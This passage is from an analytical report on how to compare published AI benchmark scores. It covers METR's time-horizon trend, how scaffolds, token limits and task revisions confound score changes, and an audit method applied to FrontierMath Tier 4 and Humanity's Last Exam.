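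The trend in ability seems more reliable than the individual horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, after rescaling, the points matched METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the time horizons from the flexible curve did. METR's chart is therefore a good record of relative ability on its tasks, but a horizon of 10 minutes may not mean that the model succeeds on half of all 10-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

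Adding longer tasks to the suite could create the same problem at the other end. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty hardly rises between one-day and one-week tasks, a slightly better model could jump from a one-day horizon to a one-week horizon. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting estimated difficulty against human time whenever a suite gains longer tasks, so readers can see any flat or steep stretches.

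### METR's update of November 2026

By 2026, the best models had become too capable for METR's suite, which could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update based on a larger suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

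The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At this rate, it grows tenfold in a year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Newsroom America gives the earlier doubling time as four months, and the new figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This 10% reduction does not mean that progress has accelerated. It is about half the reduction that came with METR's January revision, and that reduction came mostly from the change of tasks. The new figure is also within the range of 89 to 131 days that the January suite gave for different starting dates.

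The estimated human times are probably the largest source of uncertainty for the newest models. Suppose two models released a year apart have horizons of 4 hours and 40 hours. The horizon has doubled 3.3 times, or once every 3.6 months. If people actually need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, the newer model's horizon is about 20 hours and the doubling time is 5.2 months. ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times are robust does not rule this out, because an error confined to the longest tasks would affect the newest models most.

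The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that is still true, 14 points a year amounts to a doubling every 4.3 months. The agreement is some evidence that METR's choice of tasks does not explain the whole trend. But it does not rule out changes in the test setup, because better scaffolds and larger token budgets could have raised both series.

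The models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this weakness to reinforcement learning, which is easier to apply to coding and maths because a program can check the answers.

A combined time horizon could hide this difference, so it makes sense to report such tasks separately. The evaluation-design task is also still at its floor. A score of zero useful designs doesn't show how close the models came to a useful one or whether some did better than others. Grading the designs on a finer scale would give today's models different scores, which could then be compared with those of later models.

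## Finding the controlled comparisons in published results

Most people who follow AI progress cannot run the models themselves, so they rely on two published scores, often from different organisations, and whatever the publishers wrote about how they got them. Some pairs of published scores come from matching tests, and a reader can find those pairs by filling in a record for each score.

### The audit

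1. List all the scores with their dates, then all the pairs. Six scores make 15 pairs. The first and last scores get the most attention, but a pair from the middle of the series may match better.
2. For each score, write down who ran the test and nine fields: tasks, version, scaffold, prompt, tools, budget, attempts, provider and run date.
3. Write "unknown" wherever the publisher gives nothing, even if its usual practice suggests an answer.
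4. Keep the pairs that match in every field. Run dates will usually differ, which is acceptable if a change log shows that nothing else changed in between.
5. For the other pairs, find out how far the mismatched fields have moved scores on the same benchmark. Treat an unknown field as a mismatch.

Each pair then gets one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|
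| Controlled | All fields match | The size of the gain |
| Usable with a stated bound | Some fields differ or are unknown, but the gain is larger than they could plausibly explain | The direction of change and a minimum gain |
| Not interpretable | The mismatched fields could explain the whole gain, or nobody has measured their effect | Nothing about the models |

A controlled pair still needs a margin of error.

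### How large a gain has to be

The second verdict rests on a simple inequality. Let $D$ be the published gain and $G$ the gain between the two models under the newer setup. Let $U$ be the most that switching to the newer setup could have changed the older model's score. Then

$$D - U \le G \le D + U$$

Suppose a score rises from 30% to 75% in a year, and no plausible change of setup would move scores on that benchmark by more than 25 points. The gain due to the models themselves is then between 20 and 70 points. The newer model is clearly better, but that range is too wide to be useful for a forecast.

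No value of $U$ works for every benchmark. If a test allowed only a few hundred tokens per problem, a model that could solve most of the problems might solve none, and the setup effect would be as large as the model's whole score.

Ordinary settings can come close to this extreme. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

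| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |

A bound on the scaffold effect has to come from the same benchmark as the two scores being compared, and from settings close to theirs. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found a scaffold effect of 11 points for GPT-5. A reader who applied that bound to Astra's best scores in the two scaffolds, 62.7% and 99.9%, would attribute at least 26 points of the difference to a better model, although both scores belong to the same one. Using 80 points as the bound everywhere would be the opposite mistake, because it would rule out nearly every gain ever published.

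OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its release table. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold with two settings changed, but the footnote doesn't give Sol's scaffold. Since the table reports each model's best score at any effort, the 45-point difference between scaffolds at high effort is a reasonable bound on how much the scaffold contributed to the 92-point increase, which leaves a gain of at least 47 points. If Sol ran in the standard scaffold, the controlled gain is 55 points, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in that scaffold.

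One weakness of this calculation is that the inequality requires the setup's effect on Sol, the older model, but ARC Prize measured it on Astra. Sol might have gained more from the Provider Adapter than Astra did. A bound is safest when the effect is measured on a model of the same generation as the older one.

### What each kind of source leaves out

| Source | Usually the same for both models | Often missing or different |
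|---|---|---|
| Developer's release table | Tasks, version | Scaffold, prompt, budget, attempts, run date |
| Open leaderboard, entrants' own scaffolds | Tasks, graders | Scaffold version, budget, effort spent on tuning |
| Leaderboard with one standard scaffold | Tasks, scaffold, prompt, tools | Scaffold version at each date, provider, number of runs |
| Epoch AI's own runs | Tasks, scaffold, prompt, tools, budget | Which older models it reran after a change |
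| Independent crossed study | Everything except the model | Recent models, full task sets |

A release table can list models side by side without giving enough detail to show that they were tested under the same conditions. For FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI gives the benchmark version and five models' scores, but not the scaffold, prompt, token budget or number of attempts. It also doesn't say who ran the three Claude models. In a general note, OpenAI says the GPT models were run in its research environment or through its developer interface.

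The footnotes are often the most useful part of such a page. On one test of software exploits, the table shows 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. According to a footnote, Sol's score is an artifact of a 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The setup therefore changed the older model's score by 6 points on the same benchmark. With the higher score, the gain falls from 33.5 points to 27.5, so that limit, at least, doesn't change which model scores higher.

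By contrast, OpenAI discloses in another footnote that Astra received an extra message on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, telling it to avoid needless test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI notes that it did not optimise this prompt for the test, but the footnote is attached only to Astra's scores. Astra leads Sol by 5.8 points on the main version, and the result comes with no estimate of the message's effect.

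It also helps to take both scores from the same table, rather than taking the older model's score from its own release page. OpenAI warns in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 that graders, datasets and other details change over time, so scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

An open leaderboard such as SWE-bench Verified's lists a model and a scaffold for each entry, but a scaffold can change between entries that list the same name. The three epam-ai-run submissions described earlier used the same model and differed by 23 points. A pair of entries is a controlled comparison if one team submitted both, using different models and the same scaffold version. Far more pairs qualify if the leaderboard runs every model in one standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, provided the scaffold has not changed between the two dates.

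ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its scaffolds and labels each one. Its results for Astra include the reasoning effort and cost of each run, which most leaderboards omit, but they don't include the run dates or how many times the model played each game.

Epoch AI publishes its prompt, tools, token limits and a dated change log, so a reader can reconstruct most of the setup at any date. Its benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* is controlled by design, because Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open mathematical problems and a budget of \$300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, solving two problems. A later model's score will be comparable if Epoch AI keeps the same problems, scaffold and prices, though Astra's score is so low that solving one more problem would raise it by 50%.

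Crossed studies give the cleanest measurements of gains, but their scores cannot be added to a published series. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones because they used smaller task sets and larger budgets. Readers can use the difference between two models' scores within such a study, but not the absolute scores.

Even a consistent evaluator has to make judgements that can decide a result. METR (2026) reports that its Time Horizon 1.1 measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it handled the runs. The audit record should include caveats like this, because two scores can match in all nine fields even if the evaluator reviewed the runs more strictly for one than for the other.

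### FrontierMath Tier 4: from about 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score at its launch on 11 July 2025 was about 5%, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the test changed over these 14 months, though its name stayed the same.

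FrontierMath Tier 4 launched with 50 problems, two of them public. Results on Epoch AI's site come from the other 48, so a score of 5% means two or three problems solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, two problems were found to be faulty in January 2026. One had a grading error, so Epoch AI re-scored the saved answers. The other had a mistake in its wording, so Epoch AI reran that problem, but only for models whose overall score was above 10%.

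A much larger revision followed in June 2026. Epoch AI screened the problems with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and mathematicians then checked each one, as henry describes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, leaving 43. Two of these are still public, so the private set has 41, and roughly 27 to 31 of those are unchanged since launch.

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of all FrontierMath problems were faulty, but the June update addressed errors in 42% of them. A published error rate is therefore a poor bound on how far a revision might move scores. Independent audits may help. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a series of Benchmark Reviews in which Epoch AI audits benchmark quality.

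Epoch AI's scaffold changed less. The prompts on its old and new pages are identical, and the model gets a Python tool that stops any command after 30 seconds. The main change since launch was a higher token limit, though Epoch AI also upgraded software and loosened its rule on failed runs. It raised the limit tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models were running out of tokens more and more often. The limit in the prompt is now 1,000,000 tokens, so the launch limit must have been 100,000. Epoch AI reran some recent, high-performing models after the change but did not name them.

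The record for three of the scores looks like this:

| Field | Launch record, July 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | about 5% | 19% | 97.6% |
| Private problems | 48 | 48 | probably 41 |
| Version | first | 1.1 | 2 |
| Source of the score | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | OpenAI |
| Scaffold, prompt and tools | Epoch AI's | Epoch AI's | unknown |
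| Token limit | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | unknown |
| Attempts per problem | probably one | one | unknown |
| Provider | unknown | unknown; three runs lost to errors | unknown |

The right-hand column is mostly unknown because OpenAI published the score without its setup, but the number of problems can be worked out from the scores. Forty correct answers out of 41 is 97.6%, and the Claude models' scores in the same table also correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. Sol's 83.0% is slightly off, since 34 out of 41 is 82.9%, so OpenAI may have rounded it to a whole percentage first or averaged several runs.

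The launch record and Astra's score differ in tasks and version, so they are not a controlled comparison, and every other field for Astra is unknown. A reader can check whether the pair is still usable by assuming the worst about each change.

The first difference to check is in the tasks. If the launch model solved three problems, all still in the benchmark, and would also have solved every problem that Epoch AI later repaired (at most 14), it would have solved at most 17 of the 41 problems in version 2, or 41%. This estimate is far too generous to a model that solved almost none of the other problems.

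A bound on the effect of the setup should come from FrontierMath itself. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort from early 2025, before Tier 4 existed. OpenAI reported over 32%, and Epoch AI measured 11% in its own scaffold. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different selection of problems. The 21-point gap includes any effects of all three, and o3-mini is from roughly the same generation as the launch models, so the gap is a sensible bound.

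Adding 21 points to 41% gives 62%, which is still 35 points below Astra's 97.6%, so the pair is usable with a stated bound. For the test to explain the entire gain, a better setup would have had to add 56 points beyond the generous allowance for the tasks, nearly three times the discrepancy for o3-mini.

The tenfold increase in the token limit is the biggest gap in this argument, because a very tight limit can have a large effect and nobody seems to have published the launch model's score at 1,000,000 tokens. One result from Tier 4 itself is reassuring. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% both in ChatGPT's web app, where it could search the web, and in Epoch AI's usual scaffold before the limit went up. The two runs solved partly different problems, for a combined 17%. With only six successes in each run, there could be a true difference of 10 points, but probably not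 one of 50.

Provider errors matter less. Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, with such errors on 8 of its 48 problems. Even if it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%, still far below Astra.

OpenAI also had an advantage over its competitors because it funded FrontierMath and, in version 1, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. If it had trained its models on those 28, they should score higher on them than on the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the opposite for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.4 Pro on the problems it could see, but Astra would need its own check.

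The other pairs in the series get different verdicts:

| Pair | Published gain in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Launch record and GPT-6 Astra | about 93 | Usable with a bound: at least 35 points |
| GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | Not interpretable |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro | 19 | Usable with a bound, if both ran in Epoch AI's scaffold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 14.6 | Not interpretable without the setup |

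GPT-5 Pro scored 13% before the token limit rose and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% after, a difference of only three problems. The next pair is much better matched, because both models were tested on the same 48 problems and the January repairs did not raise Gemini 3 Pro's score. Its three lost runs could have added at most 6 points to that score, so the gain between the two models is 13 to 19 points. But with so few problems, the unpaired 95% margin is about 18 points, and a reader would need the results for each problem to rule out chance.

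OpenAI published the Sol and Astra scores together, so the two models probably ran under similar conditions. If OpenAI confirmed that the scaffold, budget and number of attempts were the same, the comparison would be controlled. Until then, the 21-point bound still applies, and it is larger than the 14.6-point gain. Small discrepancies also matter more here, because one problem is worth about 2.4 points. That is the difference between Claude Fable 5's 87.8% in OpenAI's table and its 90.2% in henry's report.

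### Humanity's Last Exam: from 8% to 74.2%

In the January 2025 paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The published scores differ by 66 points, but the first was measured without tools and the second with them.

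The starting point was also artificially low because Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed. A model of equal ability that wasn't used to select the questions could have scored higher.

The exam has also changed since 2025, and its questions contain errors. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review the exam's text-only physics questions that have a checkable final answer. After they corrected wrong reference answers and repaired or removed flawed questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of that 31-point rise comes from removing questions, and the physics questions may be more flawed than those in other subjects, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect of errors across the whole exam, not an estimate of it.

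Repeated answers can raise a score almost as much. In the crossed study, extra submissions with feedback added 25 points on this exam. If Fable 5.2 had been allowed extra submissions with feedback and had also taken a version repaired as thoroughly as the physics questions, those two differences could explain 56 of the 66 points, and tools could well explain the other 10. In the worst case, the pair therefore fails the test that FrontierMath Tier 4 passed.

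A reader can improve this estimate by finding the missing details. If both models took the same version, the 31 points no longer count towards the difference, and tools would have to raise the 2025 model's score from 8% to about 49% to explain the rest. Comparing one model's scores with and without tools would show whether that is plausible. The comparison should use a model from early 2025 if possible, because a newer model may be much better at using a search engine. The reader should also check whether the evaluator blocked pages that contain the exam's questions.

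McFadyen and colleagues provide better evidence for the direction of change in the middle of this period. They gave their models no tools on this exam, and the newer models still solved more of the questions, which supports the claim that models improved at the exam. How much of the 66 points came from that improvement is still unknown, so the headline pair is usable only if the version did not change.

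### A few points between neighbouring releases

Large gains over a year or more can exceed a generous bound, but the gains that come with most new releases are usually too small. For example, Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond and Sol scored 94.6%, a difference of fewer than three of the benchmark's 198 questions and about one standard error. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level, so the models may also have had different numbers of chances to score high by luck.

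On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, OpenAI's table gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 65.0%, and Anthropic's announcement gives Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2%. Changing the submission rules alone can change a score by 25 points, much more than this 9-point gain. The comparison might be good if both scores came from Anthropic's standard setup, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish whether they did.

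Consistent small gains on many benchmarks are stronger evidence than a small gain on one, but only if the setups do not all favour the newer model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the Epoch Capabilities Index put Astra at 166 and Sol at 162. However, the index does not adjust for differences in setup.

### Wording for each verdict

A claim about a controlled pair can report the gain, but it should also state what the evaluator held constant: "On the same 500 tasks, with the same scaffold and 10-million-token limit, the newer model scored 8 points higher (95% interval 4 to 12)."

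For a pair usable with a bound, the writer should describe the scores before the models: "The best reported score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The problems and token limit changed in between, and OpenAI has not published its setup, but the rise is too large for these differences to explain. Models have become much better at problems like these."

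If two scores can't be meaningfully compared, a report can still include them and attribute them to whoever published them: "OpenAI reports 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond for GPT-6 Astra and 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too small to show that Astra is better at these questions." Saying that the two models are equally good would be wrong, because the test can't rule out a gain.

Claims that use words such as "doubled", "accelerated" or "slowed" require controlled pairs at three or more dates. With the bounds used here, the models' own gain on FrontierMath Tier 4 could have averaged from 2.5 to 7 points a month.
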